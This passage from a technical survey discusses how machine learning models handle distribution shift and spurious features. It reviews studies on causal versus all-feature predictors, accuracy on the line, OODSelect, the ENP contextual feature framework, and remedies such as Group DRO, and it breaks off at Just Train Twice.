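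The worst-case guarantee also holds only if the model's features include every cause. The diabetes features leave out age and family history, both major risk factors. High blood pressure is more common in older people, so it may improve predictions partly by standing in for age. More generally, non-causal features can make a model more stable when they carry information about missing causes. The missing causes make the study a weaker test of the theory but no less relevant in practice, since most predictors built from such data also lack some causes.

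The shifts may also have been too mild for causal features to predict better. Nastl and Hardt tested this with artificial data containing causes of the label, effects of the label and features with no causal link to it. They shifted each kind of variable by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. They report that using all features worked best unless the effects of the label shifted strongly and nothing else shifted, in which case using only the causes worked better.

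In the real data, the measured change in the relation between features and label was small for some tasks (0.10 for diabetes and 0.01 for childhood lead exposure) and very large for others (641 for food stamps and 13 million for unemployment). This range is so wide that the measure is hard to interpret, but models that used all features predicted better than models that used only causal features at both ends of the range.

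Nastl and Hardt state that their findings "don't contradict the theory", and conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. They also point out that causal relations themselves vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

They offer one simple explanation for why using all the features works well. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, and people with the same features have the same chance of the label everywhere, then the most accurate predictor in one environment is also the most accurate in the others. This cannot be the full explanation, since Liu and colleagues found that the relation between features and label often does change in such tables. But the relation can change without reversing, so a feature that predicts the label less well in a new environment may still be useful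 there.

Nastl and Hardt think it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods succeed. They suggest two places to look. One is a 1990s model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could be treated at home. In its training data, patients with asthma died less often than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If hospitals followed a model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk, they would send asthma patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

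The other is a set of models trained on a hospital's records from 2001 and 2002. Their accuracy fell sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but fell much less if researchers had grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity before training. If these groups reflect causes, the case supports causal modelling.

### The same pattern in images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported a similar result with images four years earlier. Previous papers on predicting in new environments were hard to compare because they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, since a developer has no data from the new environment to choose them with. They built DomainBed, a shared testing system with seven image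 datasets, nine methods and three ways of choosing settings, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on every dataset.

DomainBed later grew, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) counts 14 methods in it. According to this study, DomainBed showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent testing rather than better methods.

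Miller and colleagues (2021) reported a related pattern, called accuracy on the line. When they compared many models on the same pair of environments, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. The formal condition is that, for some numbers a and ε, every model f satisfies:

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε

Here acc_ID is a model's accuracy in the training environments, acc_OOD is its accuracy in the new one, and ε is a small tolerance. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. If a is 2 and ε is 0, a model with 98% accuracy in the training environments has 84% in the new one, and a model with 84% has 69%. Both models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. If a is negative, the ranking reverses.

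Accuracy on the line seems to imply that harmful features are rare. If models commonly gained in-distribution accuracy from features that fail elsewhere, the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy should often be among the worst in new environments. Teney and colleagues (2023) found such reversals in some real datasets when they compared a more diverse set of models, but studies usually find that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better in new environments.

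### What a test needs to reveal a harmful feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that most of the standard datasets are unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious features, because their misleading correlations do not change in a harmful way. A model trained in the ordinary way then does well whether or not it relies on such features.

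They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal this reliance. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words. In the new environment, the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

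Colored MNIST, where shape is right 75% of the time everywhere and colour 85% of the time in the pooled training data, shows why. Suppose a group of models differ only in how often they follow colour instead of shape. If a model follows colour in a share m of cases, and colour agrees with the label q% of the time in the new environment, its accuracies in percent are:

In training: 75 + 10m

In the new environment: 75 + (q − 75)m

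| How often the model follows colour | Training accuracy | New environment, q = 80 | New environment, q = 60 | New environment, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the time | 80% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| Always | 85% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

When q, the accuracy of colour in the new environment, is 80%, the models that rely most on colour are best in both environments, so they score highest on a test meant to detect that reliance. The ranking reverses only when q falls below 75%, the accuracy of shape. At 60%, colour still predicts the label better than chance, but a model that follows it does worse than one that follows shape.

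Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the datasets in DomainBed and in WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, and found that most show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's account of this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, adds that they examined CivilComments, a large collection of online comments. They recommend that future tests use natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change many correlations at once.

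However, a test can show accuracy on the line without being harmless. The models in the table differ only in their reliance on colour, but real models also differ in general ability. A larger pretrained network may recognize both familiar and unfamiliar animals better than a small one. If such differences are large enough, models that are more accurate in one environment will also be more accurate in the other, even if a misleading background lowers every model's accuracy.

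These tests can also be circular if researchers keep only the datasets where ordinary training fails. The results will then show which methods work under harmful shifts, but not how often such shifts occur, and a developer deciding whether to give up a useful feature needs to know both. Success on one such dataset doesn't show that a method will avoid every spurious feature, since another dataset may contain a different one.

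### Subsets where the relation reverses

A dataset may show accuracy on the line overall but contain many examples on which the models with the best training accuracy do worst. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect to find such examples. They train hundreds or thousands of different models on the training environments and record which examples from the new environment each model classifies correctly. They then search for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between the models' accuracy and their training accuracy is lowest. Trying every subset would be impossible, so they give each example a weight between 0 and 1, adjust the weights gradually, and penalize totals that differ from the required size.

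In one test, models learned to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras at three locations and were then tested on photographs from a fourth. Across all the photographs from the fourth location, the correlation between the models' accuracy there and their accuracy at the training locations was 0.89. On a subset of 1,000 of these photographs, about 16% of the total, the correlation was −0.77. Bobcats in this subset were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The remaining photographs were more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

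The largest effect was in chest X-rays. The task was to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. About 1,800 models trained on four collections, and a fifth, with 71,433 X-rays from a single institution, was the new environment. The table shows the correlation between the two accuracies for subsets chosen by OODSelect, subsets chosen at random, and the X-rays that models most often got wrong:

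| X-rays in the subset | OODSelect | Random | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues highlight a subset of 55,000 X-rays, or 77% of the total, but report its correlation as −0.60 in one part of the paper and −0.46 in another. In other datasets, the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or below made up a smaller share of the data: about half of the comments in CivilComments, about a quarter of the photographs from automatic cameras, and only 6% of the sketches in PACS, a collection of pictures in different artistic styles.

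The correlation can be strongly negative on 70% of the X-rays and still strongly positive on the full set, because correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far. Suppose each step up in training accuracy lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points on that 70% and raises it by 20 points on the other 30%. Overall accuracy then rises by 2.5 points (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5). A correlation of −0.83 on 50,000 X-rays therefore means that the better models tend to do worse on them than the other models, not that they do badly.

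### Could the method create the reversal?

Anyone who searches through enough examples will always find some that good models get wrong by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the subset using 60% of the models, adjust the method with another 20% and report correlations for the remaining 20%. Chance errors by the models used in the search would not recur in the others. The reversal also persists, but is weaker, when the models used for the search and the test belong to different families of networks. Correlations between the models' ranks give similar results, so a few unusual models do not explain the reversal.

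OODSelect chooses a subset of each size independently, yet subsets of different sizes overlap more than they would by chance. In the X-ray data, the subset differs from the full collection in its mix of patients by sex and race, and in how many have medical devices or certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The share with no abnormality is nearly the same (39% in the subset, 38% overall), so a change in that base rate does not explain the reversal.

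These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not prove that spurious features are responsible, because wrong labels could have the same effect. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to disagree with it, so accuracy on a set of mislabelled X-rays falls as models improve. Unlike a pattern produced by chance, this one would also appear in new models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the method is not just finding hard or mislabelled cases, because the examples models most often get wrong have correlations near zero.

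The table only partly supports this reply. The correlation is exactly 0.00 on the 1,000 hardest X-rays, probably because every model got all of them wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. On the 10,000 hardest, it is −0.37. Random labelling errors could hardly affect most of the collection, but the X-ray collections also follow different labelling guidelines. A model that learned the training hospitals' guidelines well might disagree with the new hospital's labels more often. This would be a real failure in the new environment, but removing a spurious feature wouldn't fix it.

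The NeurIPS conference abstract says that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, while another version says it "often" is. The evidence supports the more cautious "can be". Overall accuracy can hide large groups of examples for which better training accuracy goes with worse results, but the size of these groups varies greatly between datasets, and their cause is often unclear.

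### Why both sides can be right

Nastl and Hardt ask which features give the best accuracy in the new environments people have collected data from, while Salaudeen and his co-authors ask whether a model will fail when a correlation it relies on reverses. A feature can improve average accuracy and still cause severe failures in a minority of environments.

Suppose that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in most environments and 10% of the time in the rest, while shape agrees 75% of the time in all of them. If the rest make up a share r of environments, the average accuracy of a model that follows colour is:

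0.9(1 − r) + 0.1r = 0.9 − 0.8r

Colour's average accuracy is higher than shape's 75% as long as fewer than 18.75% of environments are reversed (r < 0.1875). If one environment in ten is reversed, colour averages 82% but scores only 10% in the reversed environment. The threshold is higher when the change is milder. If colour still agreed with the label 60% of the time in the unfavourable environments, it would have the higher average until they made up half of all environments.

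Colored MNIST has three environments, and the correlation between colour and label is reversed in one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods have poor accuracy in that environment and high accuracy in the other two. When the researchers added a second reversed environment, accuracy became much more even across environments, probably because the models always had at least one reversed environment in their training data and could learn that colour was unreliable.

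The calculation also helps in judging how much evidence Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks provide. If 18.75% of new environments were harmful enough for causal features to win, a random sample of 16 would include none of them only 3.6% of the time. If 10% were that harmful, the sample would include none 19% of the time. The 16 tasks are not a random sample, and several use the same survey. Still, the result is good evidence that using all features is better on average for tables of this kind, but only weak evidence that fewer than 10% of new environments are that harmful.

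A feature can also improve predictions on average within a single environment but worsen them for a minority. For example, a model that relies on sex to predict breast cancer can miss cancers in men.

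## A framework for choosing features by context

If a feature improves predictions for most inputs but worsens them for a minority, a developer could try to make the model use it only where it helps. Ghosal and colleagues call this aim contextual reliability, meaning that a model should do well in every context even though the features it should use vary. Their method relies on people to mark which features matter in a sample of inputs.

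### Contexts and their features

Ghosal and colleagues assume that every example comes from one of several contexts, such as driving near a crosswalk or away from one. The contexts are latent, meaning the data don't record them. Each context c has its own distribution of inputs and labels and its own set N(c) of non-spurious features. A feature belongs to N(c) if changing it changes the output of the best robust predictor for that context. For example, a neighbouring car's speed is in N(c) at a crosswalk but not on an open road.

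A context can also contain subgroups, indexed by k, such as normal traffic and a slowdown after an accident. The goal is to find parameters θ that minimize the error in the worst combination of subgroup and context:

ConErr(θ) = max over k and c of E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], with (x, y) drawn from subgroup k of context c

Suppose a driving model makes the wrong choice 2% of the time when a neighbouring car brakes to turn left, and 30% of the time when the car brakes for a hidden pedestrian. If 90% of braking cars are turning left and the rest are braking for a pedestrian, the average error is 4.8%, but ConErr is 30%.

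### Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction

The method, Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction or ENP, has four steps:

1. People look at a fraction of the training inputs and mark the features that matter in each one. They don't have to list the contexts. Someone who sees a crosswalk in a driving scene simply marks the neighbour's speed as relevant.
2. The developer trains a feature predictor on these annotations. It takes an input and outputs a set of features, so it can supply the missing annotations for the rest of the training data.
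3. The developer trains a second model, the target model, to predict the label. In each training example, a program replaces the features outside the set with zeros or random values and keeps the label. The replaced values carry no information about the label, so the target model learns not to rely on them.
4. For a new input, the feature predictor chooses the set, the program replaces the other features, and the target model makes its prediction.

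Ghosal and colleagues separate the two models because they think training a single network runs into a chicken-and-egg problem. Recognizing crosswalks improves a network's predictions only if it uses the neighbour's speed differently there, but it can't learn to do that until it recognizes crosswalks. With annotations, a network can learn to recognize the context directly.

### A model with two contexts

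Ghosal and colleagues compare ENP with four alternatives in a simplified problem. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are three features. The table shows a one-dimensional example, where N(0, v) is again noise with variance v:

| Feature | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | y + N(0, 1) | y + N(0, 1) |
| x₂ | y + N(0, 0.25) | −y + N(0, 4) |
| x₃ | 1 + N(0, η²) | −1 + N(0, η²) |

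The feature x₁ is equally reliable in both contexts. In context 1, x₂ is the better predictor, but in context 2 it is noisy and its relation to the label reverses. The third feature carries no information about the label and only indicates the context. The annotations mark x₁ and x₂ as relevant in context 1, and only x₁ in context 2.

Consider a linear classifier that answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. If F(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the classifier's accuracy is:

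Context 1: F((w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁² + 0.25w₂²))

Context 2: F((w₁ − w₂) / √(w₁² + 4w₂²))

With unlimited data, the methods give these results:

| Method | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, nearly all data from context 1 | 1 and 4 | 98.7% | 35.5% |
| IRM | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Worst-context training | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Separate models | 1 and 4; 1 and −0.25 | 98.7% | 86.8% |
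| ENP with correct masks | 1 and 4, with x₂ set to 0 in context 2 | 98.7% | 84.1% |

Ordinary training relies mostly on x₂ because x₂ is the better feature in the common context, but its classifier does worse than guessing in the rare context. Ghosal and colleagues restrict IRM to x₁, the only informative feature whose relation to the label is the same in both contexts. Worst-context training, which they call conDRO, minimizes the highest loss across all combinations of subgroup and context. Any positive weight on x₂ lowers accuracy in context 2, and any negative weight lowers it in context 1, so conDRO also uses only x₁.

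Separate models are the most accurate with unlimited data, but they waste data when one context is rare. If 5 of 100 training examples come from context 2, the second model must learn the weight on x₁ from those 5, although x₁ works the same way in the other 95. ENP learns it from all 100. Ghosal and colleagues derive upper bounds on how much worse each method can do on new data than in training. With 5% of the data from context 2, the bound for that context is about 4.5 times as high for separate models as for ENP. In simulations with 100 examples, ENP also stayed closer to its unlimited-data accuracy than separate models or worst-context training did to theirs.

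ENP's advantage in this example is entirely in context 1. Its accuracy in its worst context is 84.1%, the same as for IRM and worst-context training, so it is no better by the standard of worst-case accuracy. In context 2 it does slightly worse than a separate model, because a reversed feature still carries some information. By the definition of N(c), x₂ is in fact non-spurious in context 2, since the best predictor there gives it a weight of −0.25. Ghosal and colleagues leave it out because it is so noisy, which costs 2.7 percentage points here. (Their own proof would put ENP at only 55% in context 2, because it removes x₂'s signal but keeps its noise. Setting x₂ to zero removes both.)

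### Corrupted Waterbirds

For their first experiment, Ghosal and colleagues heavily blurred and cropped 5% of the birds in Waterbirds. As with the blurred photographs of cows and camels, a model should use the background for these birds and ignore it for clear ones. The researchers annotated 10% of the training images, which was enough for the feature predictor to detect corrupted birds with 99.9% accuracy. The program then used the dataset's outlines of the birds to add noise to the background of every image with a clear bird.

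Worst-group accuracy was 67% for ordinary training and 72.8% for ENP. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, reached only 60%, probably because it trained the network to ignore backgrounds even when the bird was blurred. Worst-context training and a version of ENP that used the true contexts both reached 73%, but they needed a context label for every training image. ENP was therefore about as accurate as worst-context training and needed fewer annotations.

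The score excludes blurred birds on the wrong kind of background, on the grounds that no model could identify them. But these are the images where relying on the background gives the wrong answer, so the score counts only the blurred birds that this strategy gets right. In the test set, backgrounds are unrelated to the birds, so judging an unrecognizable bird by its background is no better than random guessing.

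There is better evidence that backgrounds help identify blurred objects when the usual correlations hold. *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (2024) combined an object classifier with a background classifier and tested the combination on MS COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. When only the object was blurry, the combination was more accurate than the object classifier alone at almost every level of blur. It was also more accurate when the whole image was blurry.

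### Noisy MountainCar

MountainCar is a simulated control problem where a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The return falls by one point for every time step until the car reaches the top, and an attempt ends after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means failure. Ghosal and colleagues trained models to imitate 100 demonstrations by an expert. The inputs were the car's position, its velocity and the previous action.

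The expert often repeats its previous action, so a model can predict the expert well by copying that action. A model that does this repeats its own mistakes when it drives by itself. A driver normally needs only position and velocity, so the best policy ignores the previous action. But Ghosal and colleagues added noise to the velocity in part of the valley, with a standard deviation as large as the car's top speed. There, the previous action helps show which way the car is heading.

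| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Imitation without the previous action | −170.4 |
| Imitation with the previous action | −194.0 |
| Learning which features cause the expert's actions | −188.3 |
| Exploring states where the models are uncertain | −195.2 |
| Worst-context training | −188.3 |
| ENP, 10% annotated | −139.5 |

Always ignoring the previous action worked better than always using it, and using it selectively worked better still. The method that learns causes by trying out policies often discarded the previous action. Over ten runs, ENP's average varied by ±13.6 and the best alternative's by ±9.7. This is the clearest success of the three experiments, but it is also the simplest problem because only one feature changes its role. The feature predictor identified the noisy states perfectly on held-out data.

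### Waymo trajectories

The third experiment uses recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The task is to predict the path of a self-driving car, and each nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian counts as a feature. The annotations come from *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which showed people scenes from the self-driving car's point of view and asked them to select the road users that mattered to it.

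Ghosal and colleagues trained a feature predictor on 20% of the annotated scenes, and it agreed with the human labels 84.9% of the time. During the main model's training, a program randomly deleted road users that the predictor had classified as irrelevant. The main model outputs six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. In test scenes without the road users that people considered irrelevant, the error was 0.817 with ordinary training and 0.774 with ENP, about 5% lower. Deleting road users at random during training reduced the error only to 0.815, and deleting them only in scenes with human annotations reduced it to 0.801.

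These comparisons show that the annotations are useful and that extending them to unannotated scenes helps further, but they don't test the whole method. Human labels determined which road users were missing from the test scenes, so the feature predictor was not tested. Ghosal and colleagues also report errors only for these altered scenes, although a self-driving car will normally encounter complete ones. Because the relevant road users are present in every test scene, the results don't show whether the model makes better use of a neighbour's braking at crosswalks.

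### What the framework adds to a flexible model

In all three experiments, a model can infer the context from the input, so a sufficiently flexible model could treat each context differently without annotations. If the input reveals the context, the predictor with the lowest average error also has the lowest possible error in each context, because it can give the best answer for each input separately.

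The two-context problem illustrates this. Suppose x₃ has no noise, so that it is always 1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2. A single classifier can then use the score:

x₁ + 1.875x₂ + 2.125x₂x₃

The total weight on x₂ is 4 in context 1 and −0.25 in context 2, so this classifier matches the two separate models and beats ENP in context 2. Ordinary training would find it with enough data if the developer included the product x₂x₃ as an input. IRM's definition would allow it too, because the relation between the label and all three features together is the same in both contexts. The poor results for ordinary training and IRM in the table therefore come partly from limiting them to a linear rule or to x₁.

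Annotations can still help when data is limited. Ghosal and colleagues repeated their simulations with a neural network flexible enough to represent the best rule. ENP still did better than ordinary training, worst-context training and separate models. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result also suggests that annotations can help. In their proof, a shortcut prevents a network from learning a rule that combines two inputs, and choosing features by context requires such a rule.

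In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a way to estimate how much data is enough for a model to favour a more complex rule over a simpler one. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions across all the examples. Suppose a shape-based rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a colour-based one but needs, on average, half a bit less correction per example. The shape-based rule then gives the shorter total description once there are more than 4,000 examples.

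They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with a third cue, a small watermark drawn from a different set of patterns in each environment. Across many settings, the predicted amount of data at which networks switched features correlated with the observed amount at 0.976. More data did not always make the networks more robust. In the experiment with informative watermarks, the networks relied on the digit's shape most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they learned to use the watermark, which predicted the label better in training but could fail in a new environment.

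A second reason to use annotations is that they can add information missing from the training data. If a watermark is informative in every training environment, no amount of data from those environments will show that it is about to become useless. But a person who expects the watermark to change can mark it as irrelevant. In Corrupted Waterbirds, the annotations similarly indicate in advance that the model should not rely on the background when the bird is clear.

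It is still unclear how useful annotations are compared with other uses of the same effort. None of the three experiments measures how many additional training examples would produce the same improvement. For Corrupted Waterbirds, a developer could blur more birds, which takes almost no effort. Annotations seem more valuable for traffic, where hidden pedestrians are rare and nobody can safely stage thousands of near-accidents.

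### Who decides which features matter

The definition of N(c) refers to the best robust predictor for each context. Anyone who had that predictor wouldn't need ENP, so in practice somebody has to guess which features it would use. In Corrupted Waterbirds and Noisy MountainCar, the researchers knew which features these were because they had added the blur and the noise themselves. In the Waymo experiment, the labels reflect what people think a driver should pay attention to, which is closest to the standard Bell and Wang call human-likeness.

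People can misjudge features that matter only in combination. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that annotators judged each road user in the Waymo scenes separately, but the test removes them in groups. If two parked cars block a lane, removing either one changes nothing, so an annotator could reasonably call each irrelevant. Removing both opens the lane, so a good model should change its prediction, but the test would count that change as a lack of robustness.

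The feature predictor makes further mistakes. If it classifies each road user correctly 84.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will classify every road user correctly in only 19% of scenes with ten road users. Many of these errors will be harmless, but missing a car that is braking for a pedestrian could be fatal.

Language models can write the annotations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot learns from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads each instruction and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. When the instruction was clear, it marked every relevant number, but 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. When the instruction was ambiguous, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant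 numbers, and 47% of those it marked were irrelevant. Having a language model first use the demonstration to clarify the instruction cut the irrelevant share to about 30%, but slightly raised the share of relevant numbers missed.

Hwang and colleagues also compared two ways of using these annotations. One sets the numbers marked irrelevant to zero, so if the language model wrongly excludes the laptop's position, the robot can't learn to avoid the laptop. The other keeps all the numbers and adds a penalty whenever changing one marked irrelevant changes the robot's evaluation of the scene. Both worked well with perfect annotations. With the language model's annotations, setting numbers to zero performed poorly, while the penalty still improved on training without annotations. ENP also hides the excluded features from the target model, so it is probably vulnerable to the same kind of mistake.

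Other methods don't need feature annotations. In *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates*, Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2024) train a network to select different subsets of features for different values of the context variables. The developer only has to specify those variables, but a method that learns from training labels alone has no basis for rejecting a feature that predicts well in training and fails later.

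Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, instead let the classifier's confidence decide. Their program finds the objects in a photograph, classifies both the best crop and the whole image, and uses the more confident of the two answers, after adjusting for how clearly each crop shows an object. The table gives the accuracy of one network, with a version trained on crops to classify the objects:

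| Dataset | Whole image | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, everyday photographs | 82.4% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| FungiTastic, species of fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because networks misclassify them | 10.4% | 38.0% | 31.8% |
| Spawrious, dog breeds on backgrounds that change in the test | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

Backgrounds are informative in the first two datasets, and the combined method does slightly better there than either classifier alone. In the other two, where backgrounds often mislead, the combined method keeps most of the benefit of cropping but scores 6 and 11 points lower than using the object only. A network that has learned to recognize breeds by their surroundings can be very confident when it is wrong, so confidence is only a partial substitute for knowing which feature to trust. On Waterbirds, another network's worst-group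 accuracy was 88.5% with whole images, 92.1% with the object only and 91.4% with both.

### Contexts missing from the training data

Ghosal and colleagues do not try to handle new contexts, and the maximum in their objective covers only contexts in the training data. Suppose a self-driving car's training data includes crosswalks but not deer, and a neighbouring car brakes for a deer on a country road. The feature predictor will probably classify the scene as an open road and exclude the neighbouring car's speed. A target model with access to all the features might have slowed the car down.

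Some methods use unlabelled inputs from a new environment to detect signs of change. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, train a model to adjust its predictions as it receives these inputs one by one. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, still choose a set of features, but do so once for the whole environment. They train one predictor for each candidate set on the pooled training data, then measure its error in each training environment. They then train a selector to predict which predictor will do best from simple statistics of the inputs, such as variances and correlations. In a new environment, the selector chooses a predictor using those statistics alone.

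Their main example has a hidden cause U, a recorded cause C and a stand-in X for the hidden cause:

Y = U + C + N(0, 1), X = U − C + N(0, 1)

Both causes have mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from C alone is C, with an average squared error of 2. The best prediction from both features is 1.5C + 0.5X, with an error of 1.5. If X gains extra noise with variance v, the second predictor's error rises to 1.5 + 0.25v, so dropping X is better once v exceeds 2. The selector can detect this without labels, because the variance of X minus the variance of C rises from 2 to more than 4. A wider spread in C does not make X less useful, and it raises both variances equally, so the difference stays the same.

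In simulations and two applications, this approach predicted better than using any fixed set of features, although the improvement was small when the task was to predict income from census data. It requires training environments in which X sometimes becomes unreliable, since otherwise the selector cannot learn the signs. Zuo and Wang also prove that in some cases no statistic of the inputs is enough. In their example, this happens if either the variance of U or the noise variance of X rises from 1 to 4:

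| Change | Variance of X | Error with C alone | Error with C and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| U varies more | 6 | 5 | 2.25 |
| X is noisier | 6 | 2 | 2.25 |

Using X cuts the error by more than half if U varies more, but slightly increases it if X is noisier. The recorded inputs have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so a developer would need labels from the new environment, or outside knowledge of what had changed, to decide correctly whether to use X.

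## Remedies that remove features or balance groups

In most remedies for spurious features, someone decides once which feature is spurious, and the developer then hides it from the model or changes the training so that relying on it no longer lowers the loss. These remedies are simpler than choosing features separately for each input or environment, which requires annotations, or training environments where a feature sometimes fails.

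Researchers have treated different features as spurious in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues predict hair colour and treat gender as spurious. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) treats gender as the core feature and hair colour as spurious. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) predicts whether someone is wearing lipstick and treats earrings as spurious.

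### Masking, augmentation and rebalancing

Masking replaces a named feature with a neutral value, both in training and in use. For example, Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "male", with a special token before training a filter for toxic comments.

Augmentation keeps the feature but varies it at random, so that it stops predicting the label. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, often with the name of a carton factory. When they laid a similar watermark over every test image, a standard network's accuracy across all 1,000 categories fell from 76% to 49%. Their augmentation lays the watermark over random training images, regardless of category.

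Both methods require a developer to name the cue before training. Neither needs labels for the cue, only a program that can find or add it. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) tries to avoid naming the cue by adding a lens, a component that alters a small part of each image before classification. When the training images had a watermark that revealed the class, the lens raised accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 52.4% to 61.0%. When no cue was added, accuracy was 78.9% without the lens and 76.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The developer still has to guess the size of the cue. For one artificial cue, the best setting was about 2.5% of the image, roughly the area the cue covered.

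Rebalancing changes how often each example is used in training without altering the example itself. The developer divides the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected feature, and draws equally often from each. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Another version discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. Both versions need a group label for every training example, so someone must record the background of each photograph as well as the type of bird.

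### Group DRO

Rebalancing assumes that small groups are the difficult ones. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, instead measures how difficult each group is during training. It uses the same groups and looks for the parameters θ with the lowest loss in the worst one:

minimize over θ the value of max over g of E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], with (x, y) drawn from group g

The algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With an exaggerated step size of 1, updating both groups changes their weights to 0.27 and 0.73.

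Group DRO does little for a large network that can fit every training example, because the training loss falls to almost zero in every group and there is little left to reduce. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues then made the usual penalty on large weights a thousand times as strong, which stopped the networks from memorizing the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training.

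Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. In the Waterbirds dataset, this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

In a final comparison, they tuned all three methods over the same range of penalties and chose the best version by worst-group accuracy:

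| Dataset | Suspected feature | Ordinary training | Rebalancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | Negation words | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Rebalancing apparently overemphasized the rarest group in MNLI at the expense of the others. Group DRO helped there even though Joshi and colleagues consider negation necessary for the task. It only requires a low loss on examples with and without the word "not", so a model can still use the word. Wrongly treating negation as spurious is therefore less harmful with Group DRO than with masking, which would delete "not" from sentences whose meaning depends on it.

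### Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

Group labels for a whole training set are expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's own mistakes as a substitute:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
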